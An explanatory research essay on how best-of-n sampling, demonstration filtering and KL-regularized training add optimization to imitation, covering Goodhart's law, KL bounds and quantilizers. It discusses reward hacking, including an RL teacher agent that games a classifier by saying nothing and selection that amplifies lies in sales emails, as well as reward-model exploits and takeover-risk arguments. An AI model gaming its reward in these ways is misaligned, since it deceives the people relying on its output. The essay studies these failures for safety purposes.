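# Best-of-n sampling, demonstration filtering and self-training: how selection adds optimization to imitation

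## Imitation, proxy scores and why selection counts as optimization

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded behavior. The recordings, called demonstrations, can be a driver's steering movements, the motions of a person guiding a robot arm, or ordinary written text. A language model is an imitator in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next word of existing documents. An imitator learns what people do in a given situation and how often they do it, but the demonstrations don't show which actions were good.

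If p is the distribution of demonstrated behavior and π0 is the imitator (the model before any selection among its outputs), the ideal result of this training is π0 = p. Training lowers the average of −ln π0(y) over the demonstrations y, which makes the demonstrations more probable under the model. That average equals the entropy of p, which is fixed, plus a measure of the mismatch between p and π0. Training can therefore shrink only the mismatch, which reaches zero when π0 = p. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe ordinary supervised training in these terms. If 70% of doctors prescribe drug A for some complaint and 30% prescribe drug B, the ideal imitator prescribes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, even if B is the better drug.

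### The argument that imitation avoids Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the pattern the law predicts. Raising the measure at first improves the thing it stands for, but once the two are no longer correlated, raising it further makes that thing worse.

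The case that imitators escape this runs as follows.

1. A Goodhart failure needs a measure that only approximates what someone wants, and a process that pushes the measure up.
2. Training an imitator pushes up only the match between its outputs and the demonstrations. No measure of how good an output is enters into it.
3. A perfect match leaves every kind of output exactly as frequent as it was among the demonstrators. That includes the odd, rare outputs on which a measure of quality would go wrong.
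4. So the imitator adds no Goodhart failures of its own, and its outputs are as good and as bad as people's.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. A model that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one, so imitation training works against that outcome. The same argument doesn't apply to a system that maximizes reward, because it selects actions for their reward even when it could work out that its designers wanted something else.

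How well a model matches a finite set of demonstrations is itself a measure, however, and a model can do well on it by memorizing them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that one can class this problem, overfitting, as a special case of Goodhart's law. Real imitators also have to guess in situations that the demonstrations do not cover. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an ideal Bayesian imitator must then give meaningful probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take, since it does not know enough to rule them out. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) offers a theoretical remedy. Its imitator deliberately understates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. A theorem then bounds the likelihood,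 under the imitator, of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The requests for help quickly become rare.

Krueger raises a different worry in the post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Humans make decisions by planning, so a model that imitates them well has presumably learned some approximate planning process, and planning is optimization. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planning in human data is a bit lazy and nowhere near an all-out search for the best plan, and that a capable predictor fitted to the whole dataset could tell the two apart. The reply seems right for a good imitator, but it leaves open what a mediocre one does. If the demonstrators were themselves pursuing a bad measure, as the writer of a clickbait headline is, the imitator will pursue it about as often as they did.

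Even if we accept the argument for a good imitator, it covers only π0, and people usually do something further with π0's outputs. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that current imitation methods tend to be only as good as the demonstrator. A developer who wants better results can draw several outputs and keep the one that looks best, which requires a way to score how good each output appears.

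### Proxy scores and the four Goodhart types

A basketball coach who cannot watch every applicant play might pick the team by height. Height is then the proxy score, s, which the coach uses to choose players. Basketball ability is the true quality, v, which the coach wants and height only approximates. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, uses this example. It can be extended to illustrate all four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

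*Regressional Goodhart* arises because choosing for the proxy also chooses for the difference between proxy and goal. In the simplest model the score is quality plus independent noise, s = v + ε. A very high score then usually means high quality and lucky noise together, and the tallest applicants turn out less gifted than their height suggested. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues give the expected quality at a given score:

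E[v | s] = E[v] + (s − E[s]) · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(ε))

When true quality and scoring error have equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Choosing the highest-scoring output is still best, because under these assumptions expected quality never falls as the score rises.

*Extremal Goodhart* can reverse the relationship. It arises when the proxy takes values so extreme that the cases behind them differ from the ordinary cases in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Someone may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a curve, and selection then reaches cases where the line and the curve diverge. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary, so that a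 rule that was correct below it fails above it. For a language model, the proxy is often a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers among which the longer were always better, which keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, as when the coach hands out high-heeled shoes. *Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when other agents exploit the proxy for their own goals, as when applicants lie about their height.

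The regressional and extremal types can arise from selection alone. Manheim and Garrabrant model both with a threshold c, admitting only cases that score at least c. Nothing in this model plans or pursues a goal, and the cases themselves don't change. A filter on the outputs of a perfectly faithful imitator fits this model, so adding one makes the second premise above, that no measure of quality enters, false of the whole system. *Embedded Agency* roughly orders the types by how strong optimization must be before they appear: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. An imitator without a filter avoids extremal Goodhart because its outputs are typical.

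### One formula for all selection

Selection by a score changes how often each output appears, and one formula covers the main ways of doing it:

π(y) = π0(y) · w(s(y)) / Z

Here π is the distribution after selection, w is a weight that grows with the score, and Z is the average weight over the imitator's samples, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula does not include true quality v, so two outputs with the same score keep their relative odds even if one is much better. An output that the imitator never produces still has probability zero after selection, since any weight times zero is zero.

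The *density ratio* w(s(y))/Z is how many times more likely an output y is after selection than before. Three weights come up often.

A threshold filter sets w = 1 for samples that score at least c and w = 0 for the rest. Z is then the keep fraction q, the share of samples that pass, and every sample that passes has a density ratio of 1/q.

Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the highest-scoring one. It gives a sample with score s the weight w = n · F(s)^(n−1), where F(s) is the share of the imitator's samples that score no higher than s, and Z = 1 if no two samples tie. The exponent is n−1 because the other n−1 samples must all score lower. *BOND* (2024), which presents a way to train a model toward its own best-of-n outputs, likewise describes best-of-n as a reweighting of the original sampling distribution.

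An exponential weight has w = exp(s/β), where a smaller β favors high scores more strongly. Reinforcement learning on language models commonly maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty for drifting from π0, and Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal solution is exactly π0 with this exponential weight. Selection and reward training are therefore closely related. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n is essentially what reward training would produce if the reward were rescaled in a particular way that preserves the ranking of outputs. The algebra suggests why, since F(s)^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) · ln F(s)), which is an exponential weight on the logarithm of an output's rank.

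The weights differ most for the highest-scoring outputs. The table gives density ratios for outputs at three positions in the imitator's score distribution. The exponential row assumes β = 1 and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.

| Selection rule | Median output | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Best of 10 | 0.02 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
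| Exponential weight | 0.6 | 3.1 | 13.3 |

The filter and best-of-10 never multiply any output's probability by more than 10. The exponential weight changes the probabilities of mid-scoring outputs only a little, but with scores of this kind it has no upper limit, and the rare outputs with the highest scores gain the most.

### Measuring the distance from the imitator

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, condenses all these ratios into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over outputs drawn from the selected distribution:

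KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A value of zero means that selection changed nothing.

If a threshold filter keeps the top 10% of outputs, every survivor has a density ratio of 1/0.1 = 10. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the survivors, so it is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Keeping 1% gives 4.6 nats, and keeping one output in a thousand gives 6.9. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI gives the general rule that restricting samples to a subset produces a KL divergence equal to minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability. OpenAI treats this divergence as the amount of optimization applied.

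A cap of 10 on the density ratio means that filtering can make a harmful output at most ten times more likely. If the imitator produces a certain disastrous output once in a million samples, the filter can raise that to at most once in 100,000. Designs known as quantilizers build on this guarantee. But suppose that 2% of the imitator's answers contain an invented citation, and that the score favors citations so strongly that all of these answers land in the top tenth. They then make up 20% of the filtered answers, which is the full tenfold increase that the cap allows. The KL divergence from the imitator is 2.3 nats, the same as it would be if the score were flawless.

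KL divergence therefore measures how much selection has taken place, not whether it helped. Gao and colleagues also warn against using it to compare different methods, because a change unrelated to the score can increase the divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially with little divergence. In their experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n did, both to improve quality and to start damaging it.

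The direction in which divergence is measured also matters. Suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator, being unsure, presses it once in a thousand times. The divergence of people from the imitator, KL(p‖π0), is then about 0.001 nats, and training keeps this quantity small. But the divergence of the imitator from people, KL(π0‖p), is infinite, because the imitator sometimes presses a button that people never press. Cohen and colleagues use a case of this form to show that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the humans it imitates.

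### Where selection enters

Developers can select the training data before an imitator exists. They train only on the demonstrations with the highest returns, or on the web pages that a classifier rates as well written. The formula applies with the data distribution p in place of π0. The resulting model may imitate flawlessly, but it imitates a population that developers selected using a proxy score.

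Developers can also select from the model's own samples and retrain it on the highest-scoring ones, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes best-of-n as the same generate-and-score routine without the retraining. After retraining, a single sample from the new model ideally comes from the selected distribution. Repeating the process compounds the selection. If a model is retrained on its top 10% of samples, then sampled and filtered to the top 10% again by the same score, the result is the top 1% of the original distribution, with outputs up to 100 times as likely as they were originally.

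Selection can also happen at the moment of use, on the model's final outputs, without changing the model. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, did this with a robot-control model in simulation. The model proposed up to 75 candidate movements at each step, and a second simulator with deliberate errors built in scored them and chose one. In a task of handing over a soda, with noise in the predicted positions of objects, the completion rate fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, over ten attempts at each setting. In another task, placing a frying pan, the predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their reward in an error-free simulator fell from just above zero to just below it. Khattar and colleagues singled out these tasks because they show the effect strongly. Across all 60 test cases, going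 from 1 candidate to 75 still raised the rate of safe completion, from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty scorers and to 49.8% with an accurate one, so the errors removed about half of the average gain from selection.

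## How best-of-n sampling changes what an imitator outputs

For a language model, best-of-n, the method that Khattar and colleagues applied to robot movements, runs as follows.

1. Take a prompt and draw n answers from the imitator, each independently of the others.
2. Compute the proxy score of every answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score, picking at random if several tie for first place, and discard the rest.

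Best-of-n sampling uses about n times as much computation as generating a single answer, plus the scoring. It needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

### The output distribution

If no two answers tie, F(s(y)) from the previous section is the share of the imitator's answers that score lower than y. For a randomly drawn answer, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed. Best-of-n is therefore equivalent to drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the largest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) sets up its proof this way.

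The largest of the n numbers is below t only if all of them are, which has probability t^n. The slope of t^n is n · t^(n−1), and this gives the density of the returned answer:

π_n(y) = n · F(s(y))^(n−1) · π0(y)

The factor n is there because y could be any of the n draws. With n = 4, the returned answer comes from the bottom half of the imitator's answers only 6% of the time, and from the top tenth 34% of the time.

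Since F is at most 1, the density ratio never exceeds n. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the chance of finding a rare exploit (an output that earns a high score without deserving it) depends on how often the imitator produces it and on the number of draws. If an exploit has probability p, the chance that it appears in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, best-of-64 returns the exploit at most 64 times in a million, but a million draws raise that limit to 63%. More common faults appear after far fewer draws. If 2% of answers contain an invented citation and those answers outscore all the others, they make up 28% of what best-of-16 returns and 73% of what best-of-64 returns.

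### Win rate and KL divergence

The answer chosen by best-of-n has a higher proxy score than a fresh answer from the imitator with probability n/(n+1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. If the proxy score were pure noise, best-of-64 would still win 98.5% of these comparisons, but its answers would be no better than the imitator's.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(n · F^(n−1)) over the returned answers, which is ln n + (n−1) times the average of ln F. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, do this calculation. For a single random answer, −ln F averages 1, and for the best of n answers it averages 1/n. So

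KL(π_n‖π0) = ln n − (n−1)/n

The last column of the table gives the keep fraction of a threshold filter with the same divergence.

| n | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Keep fraction at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 53% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.8 | 16% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.2 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.9 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

The divergence grows slowly because a new draw changes the result only if it beats every earlier one. After 1,000 draws, the next one has about a one in a thousand chance of doing so. Doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats. OpenAI describes this slow growth as the main limitation of best-of-n, which suits only small amounts of optimization. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per answer to reach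 the same divergence.

Best-of-n also achieves a high win rate for its divergence from the imitator. Beirami and colleagues compare it with redrawing until an answer passes a fixed threshold, which produces the same distribution as a threshold filter. At a divergence of 0.64 nats, redrawing wins 74% of comparisons with the imitator and best-of-4 wins 80%. Gui and colleagues derive the highest win rate that any reweighting could reach at a given divergence, and their formula gives 80.4% at 0.64 nats.

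### Where the KL formula fails

Papers on language models commonly treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that the n draws never contain the same answer twice, but a language model has a finite set of possible answers, and some prompts have very few plausible ones. If every distinct answer has its own score, the exact probability of returning y is

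π_n(y) = F(s(y))^n − F₋(s(y))^n

where F now counts the answers that score no higher than y, including y itself, and F₋ counts only those that score lower.

Their example is a model with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2. Output 1 has the higher score. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2^n, so the true divergence is

KL(π_n‖π0) = ln 2 − h(1/2^n), with h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p)

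For n = 4, the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the standard formula gives 0.64. For n = 16, the true value is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.8. As n increases further, the true value stays just below ln 2 ≈ 0.693 while the formula keeps growing with ln n, so the gap between them has no upper limit. Best-of-16 already returns output 1 almost every time, so more draws change little, and the density ratio of output 1 approaches 2 rather than n.

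Ties between different answers have a similar effect. Suppose a verifier passes 10% of answers and fails the rest. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns a random passing answer, just as a threshold filter would, and the divergence levels off at ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Choi and colleagues derive this kind of ceiling for any score with ties at the top. The upper bound still holds when scores tie, a result that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) credits to Youssef Mroueh.

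The correction hardly matters for long, varied answers. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is 0.008 nats when δ is one in a million and n = 64. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high once n reached about 20. Published comparisons that used the formula may have overstated how far best-of-n drifts from the imitator and made the method look slightly worse than it is.

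### The KL-regularized policy

The exponential weight from the previous section is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which maximizes

J(π) = E_π[s] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E_π[s] is the average proxy score under π and β sets the price of each nat. The resulting distribution is known as the *KL-regularized policy*:

π_β(y) = π0(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the imitator's average of exp(s/β)

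To see why it is the optimum, solve the definition of π_β for s and substitute the result into J. The objective becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_β, so no other distribution with the same KL divergence from the imitator as π_β has a higher average score.

The identity also implies that a method that scores almost as well as π_β, without drifting further from π0 than π_β does, must produce almost the same outputs. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if such a method's average score falls short of π_β's by at most ε, its divergence from π_β is at most ε/β.

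### When the two methods agree

Yang and colleagues use this result to show that best-of-n and the KL-regularized policy converge as outputs get longer. For outputs of m tokens (words or pieces of words), they allow a divergence of δ nats per token and set n = exp(mδ). As m grows, the divergence between the two methods, divided by m, goes to zero. Their proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. Under those assumptions, no single token can contribute an outsized share of a long answer's score, and both methods end up returning answers with the same mix of tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, which is closer to how language models work, but it still requires the score to be a sum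 of local terms.

These theorems prove less than full equivalence between the two methods. The total gap can still grow with answer length even as the gap per token vanishes. The number of samples required also grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer takes about 22,000 samples, and a 200-token answer takes nearly 500 million.

The numerical evidence that the two methods agree at practical sizes is more encouraging, though it comes from simple cases. With randomly generated probabilities and scores over more than 1,000 possible outputs, Yang and colleagues found a divergence between the two methods of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a counterexample with three possible outputs, where plain best-of-n falls well short of the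 best trade-off between score and divergence until n reaches about 50. On real model answers, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with exponential weights over 8,192 samples per prompt, and the gain in true reward followed the same scaling law.

For a single output, the best-of-n weight F^(n−1) is rarely exactly proportional to exp(s/β), because that requires ln F to increase linearly with the score s. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this happens only with one particular distribution of scores, which has a fixed maximum and exponentially fewer outputs further below it. In that distribution, no output can score far above all the others.

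### Rank and size

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or raising the top score from 10 to 10 million, doesn't change which answer it returns. The exponential weight, by contrast, depends on the size of the differences between scores.

Suppose ordinary answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the imitator produces a particular nonsense answer once in a billion samples. A fault in the reward model gives that answer a very high score. The table shows how often each method would return it, with β = 1 for the exponential weight.

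| Score of the nonsense answer | Exponential weight | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0013% | 0.0000064% |
| 20 | 23% | 0.0000064% |
| 25 | 98% | 0.0000064% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.0000064% |

Returning the nonsense answer every time gives a divergence of ln(1,000,000,000), or 20.7 nats. At β = 1 the penalty is 20.7 points, so a score of 25 more than offsets it. A larger β increases the penalty but also weakens selection among ordinary answers. If the faulty score is 1,000, β must be about 62 to keep the nonsense answer near 1% of outputs. Selection then raises the average score of the ordinary answers by only 0.016 standard deviations, so the developer loses almost all of the intended benefit. These figures describe the optimum of the training objective, and an actual training run may never sample an answer this rare.

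Ignoring the size of score differences also has drawbacks. If all answers to a prompt score between 0.500 and 0.501, the differences are probably meaningless, but best-of-64 still moves up to 3.2 nats away from the imitator to pick the top one. The exponential weight with β = 1 would leave the distribution almost unchanged. And when one rare answer is far better than the others, best-of-n gives it no more weight than if it were only slightly better.

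A single absurd score is the simplest case of a more general problem with KL penalties. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed scores, where the share of outputs above a score t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. It proves that the average score can then be made arbitrarily high while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. Moving a probability of c/t onto outputs that score above t adds roughly c to the average score, and the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. If true quality has light tails, it ends up no better than the imitator's despite the very high proxy score. This construction fails when the scores have light tails, because a small divergence then permits only a small rise in the average.

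Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models mostly appeared light-tailed. A search for adversarial text against one of them found inputs that scored only about 2 points above average and were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. Future reward models could have heavier tails, but capping the score would rule out this failure. In the nonsense-answer example, a cap of 5 would reduce the answer's frequency under the exponential weight to about 9 in 100 million, close to the 6 in 100 million under best-of-64.

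## Whether the selected samples are still human-like

The nonsense answer stayed rare under best-of-64 no matter how high it scored, which suggests a general argument that selection is safe. Selection only chooses among answers the imitator already produces, so if the imitator resembles people, the selected answers should too.

Let p be the imitator's probability of some output, or of a whole class of outputs, such as answers that contain a threat. Best-of-n can return a member of the class only if it draws one, so the formula already given for drawing a rare exploit sets a limit:

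P(best-of-n returns a member of the class) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The last step holds because the probability that at least one of n events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which here is np. Best-of-n reaches the middle value exactly when every output in the class scores higher than every output outside it. For a single output, this follows from the formula F^n − F₋^n by Beirami and colleagues, because F − F₋ = p and F^n − F₋^n is largest when F = 1.

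| Probability under the imitator | Limit for best-of-10 | Limit for best-of-100 | Limit for best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

These limits hold for any score, however faulty, but they are useful only while np is well below 1. Wahi points out that a language model normally gives every finite text some positive probability. The safety argument therefore depends on how improbable the harmful outputs are.

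### Selected answers over a long series

A typical answer from best-of-100 beats 99.3% of the imitator's answers. One such answer need not look strange, since people also give excellent answers now and then, but a series of them does. If the imitator answers 20 unrelated questions independently, the chance that all 20 answers fall in the top tenth of its scores is 1 in 10^20. With best-of-64, the chance is 98%.

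Real people are more consistent than independent draws. If one writer in a thousand always writes at the level of the selected answers, at least one human series in a thousand reaches that level, and the selected series may resemble that writer's work. How closely it does depends on the score used for selection. Selecting for clarity could produce what a gifted teacher would write, but selecting for user engagement could combine one person's flattery with another's alarmism, at an intensity neither would sustain for 20 answers.

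KL divergence also measures how easily an observer could tell two policies apart. Cohen and colleagues describe it as the average evidence that outputs provide about which of the two policies produced them. Best-of-64 gives up to 3.2 nats per answer, so three answers typically favor the selected policy over the plain imitator by more than 10,000 to 1. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation training discourages behavior that is easy to tell apart from a person's, but selection happens after that training and does not penalize the new difference.

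### When the imitator makes its own mistakes

A trained model also produces errors that no person would make. If these are 1% of its samples and they outscore everything else, best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time. If they are instead spread evenly over the top tenth of scores, they make up a tenth of the answers there, and best-of-100 returns one about 10% of the time. If the score is unrelated to the errors, their share stays at 1%, and a scorer that gives errors low scores reduces it.

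Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect high-scoring errors. In an unfamiliar situation, an ideal Bayesian imitator cannot rule out a switch to some simple new rule. The imitator gives simpler rules more probability, and "do whatever earns the most reward" is a simple rule. They prove that an optimizer can switch to a policy with nearly maximal reward while keeping a small KL divergence from the imitator, even if the demonstrators would never behave that way. More training data barely increases this divergence, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

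Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B as the imitator. A reinforcement learning agent built on the model played a teacher, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The KL divergence was capped over each 256-token conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too. With a cap of 10 nats, this happened only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

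A budget of 10 nats can make a behavior certain only if the imitator already shows it in at least one in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one human conversation in 22,000. If so, the agent's behavior was further from people's than from the imitator's. The experiment does not show that ordinary best-of-n would do the same, since best-of-64 could raise a 1-in-22,000 behavior to at most 0.3%.

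The cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which queries the demonstrator when uncertain, would avoid the problem in theory. With high probability, it never assigns an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so the np bound would apply with p as the demonstrator's probability of that action. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build a practical version.

### Selecting at every step

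The np bound applies to a single selection. An agent that edits software or trades shares takes many actions in a row, and a developer may select among n candidates for each one. Each selection can multiply an action's probability by up to n, so a trajectory (a sequence of T actions) can become up to n^T times as likely as under the imitator. With n = 4 and T = 10, that is about a million times.

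If the imitator continues with a harmful ten-step plan one time in four at each step, it completes the plan about once in a million attempts. The table shows how often it completes the plan with selection if the plan's actions always score highest.

| Method | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Select once among n whole trajectories | at most 0.0004% | at most 0.0015% |
| Select among n actions at each step | 2.2% | 90% |

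Both methods sample the same number of actions, 40 for n = 4 and 160 for n = 16. Selecting among whole trajectories keeps the np bound, but it requires trying out n trajectories before committing to one, which is often impossible outside a simulator.

The KL limits add up across selections. For an image generator that removes noise over T steps and selects among n candidates every B steps, *CoDe* (2025) gives a maximum divergence of (ln n − (n−1)/n) · T/B. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports limits for a language model that selects after every 16 tokens: 2.9 nats with 2 candidates, 9.4 with 4, 18.1 with 8 and 27.7 with 16. The limit for a single selection among 16 complete answers is 1.8 nats, and it would take about 3 trillion complete answers to raise that limit to 27.7. The true divergence may be well below these limits. Developers still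 have a reason to select in blocks, because according to Beirami and colleagues it generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth of the candidates.

Tests on the imitator also become less informative. A developer could try to predict the agent's accident rate from recorded runs of the imitator by weighting each run by its density ratio. The variance of these weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the "curse of horizon". For best-of-4, the average squared weight grows by a factor of up to 2.3 per step, or up to about 3,900 over ten steps. The estimate then depends mostly on a few unusual runs, which the recordings may not include.

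A small divergence per step is also little evidence that the samples are still human-like. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened their conversations without raising the total KL budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies remained about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added little more. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

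### Rare harmful acts by people

A perfect imitator would also reproduce the harmful things that people occasionally do. If 0.5% of human sales emails contain a lie about the product, and such lies increase sales, choosing the draft with the highest predicted sales out of 64 will produce an email with a lie up to 27% of the time. A person could have written any of the selected emails, but selection makes lies more frequent than they are in human emails.

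*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* observes that people tolerate some events with a one-in-ten chance but keep most truly devastating ones below 1%. If the imitator has at most a 1% chance of causing such an event in each sample, best-of-100 can still raise the chance to as high as 63%. Imitating people protects against such acts only because people rarely commit them, so a developer needs to know the human rate and keep n far below its inverse.

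### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a selection rule in 2015 that limits this kind of harm even when nobody knows which acts cause it. The rule, called a *q-quantilizer*, is a threshold filter that keeps the top fraction q of the imitator's outputs, ranked by proxy score, and picks one of them at random.

Write true quality as the proxy score minus a hidden cost: v = s − C, where C is never negative. The designer does not know which outputs carry the cost, but assumes that the imitator's average cost is at most k. The quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely, so

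E_Q[C] ≤ (1/q) · E_π0[C] ≤ k/q

where E_Q is the average over the quantilizer's outputs. Picking from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much on average as the imitator does, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives these examples.

No other rule achieves a higher average score with the same guarantee. If a rule makes some output *a* more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, the guarantee can fail. All of the hidden cost might come from *a*, in which case the imitator's average cost could still be k while the rule's exceeded k/q. A rule with the guarantee must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under that cap by giving the top-scoring outputs the full ratio of 1/q until the probabilities add up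 to one. A reader of the post *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* gives the intuition that true quality may drop sharply at a single chosen action, while random choice among many actions averages such drops out.

Best-of-10 has the same maximum density ratio as a 0.1-quantilizer, but a lower average score. With normally distributed scores, best-of-10 gains 1.54 standard deviations over the imitator and the quantilizer gains 1.75.

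The guarantee depends on how accurately the model imitates people. If people cause a disaster worth 1 million dollars once in a million acts, their average hidden cost is 1 dollar per act. If modeling errors raise the imitator's rate to once in 10,000, the average becomes 100 dollars, and the upper limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's average cost rises from 10 dollars to 1,000. MIRI also stresses that the guarantee depends on the starting distribution, and adds that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task to a ruthless maximizer if that act is very rare in the starting distribution.

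MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games because of the compounding described above. Over six steps, a 0.1-quantilizer can make a trajectory up to a million times as likely as the imitator does. This compounding does no harm if each act causes its own separate damage. If an imitator does k damage per act on average, it does Tk over T acts, and the quantilizer does at most Tk/q. But some damage depends on combinations of acts. One large sale of shares may be harmless, while a thousand in a row may crash the market. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequential decisions by treating the hidden damage as an unknown penalty in the reward. This generalizes the repeated case where each act does separate damage, and the post gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

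### When to imitate, quantilize or maximize

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score never underrates an output. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) drops this assumption and asks which rule then has the best worst case. The difference v − s can now be a hidden gain or a hidden loss, and the demonstrations guarantee only that it averages at least −k.

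| Possible hidden effects | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No gains, unlimited losses | Quantilize | average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q |
| Unlimited gains, losses of at most c | Maximize or imitate | highest score minus c, or the imitator's average score minus k |
| Unlimited gains and losses | Imitate | the imitator's average score minus k |

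Allowing hidden gains up to a fixed limit, rather than none, changes the guarantee in the top row, but quantilizing is still the best choice. Unlimited gains destroy the guarantee because they can hide losses in the average. Each act that a filter keeps could carry a loss of a million, while the acts it discards carry gains large enough to make the demonstrations look fine as a whole. Even if losses cannot exceed c, the quantilizer may suffer the full loss on everything it keeps. A maximizer would lose no more than that and would earn the highest score.

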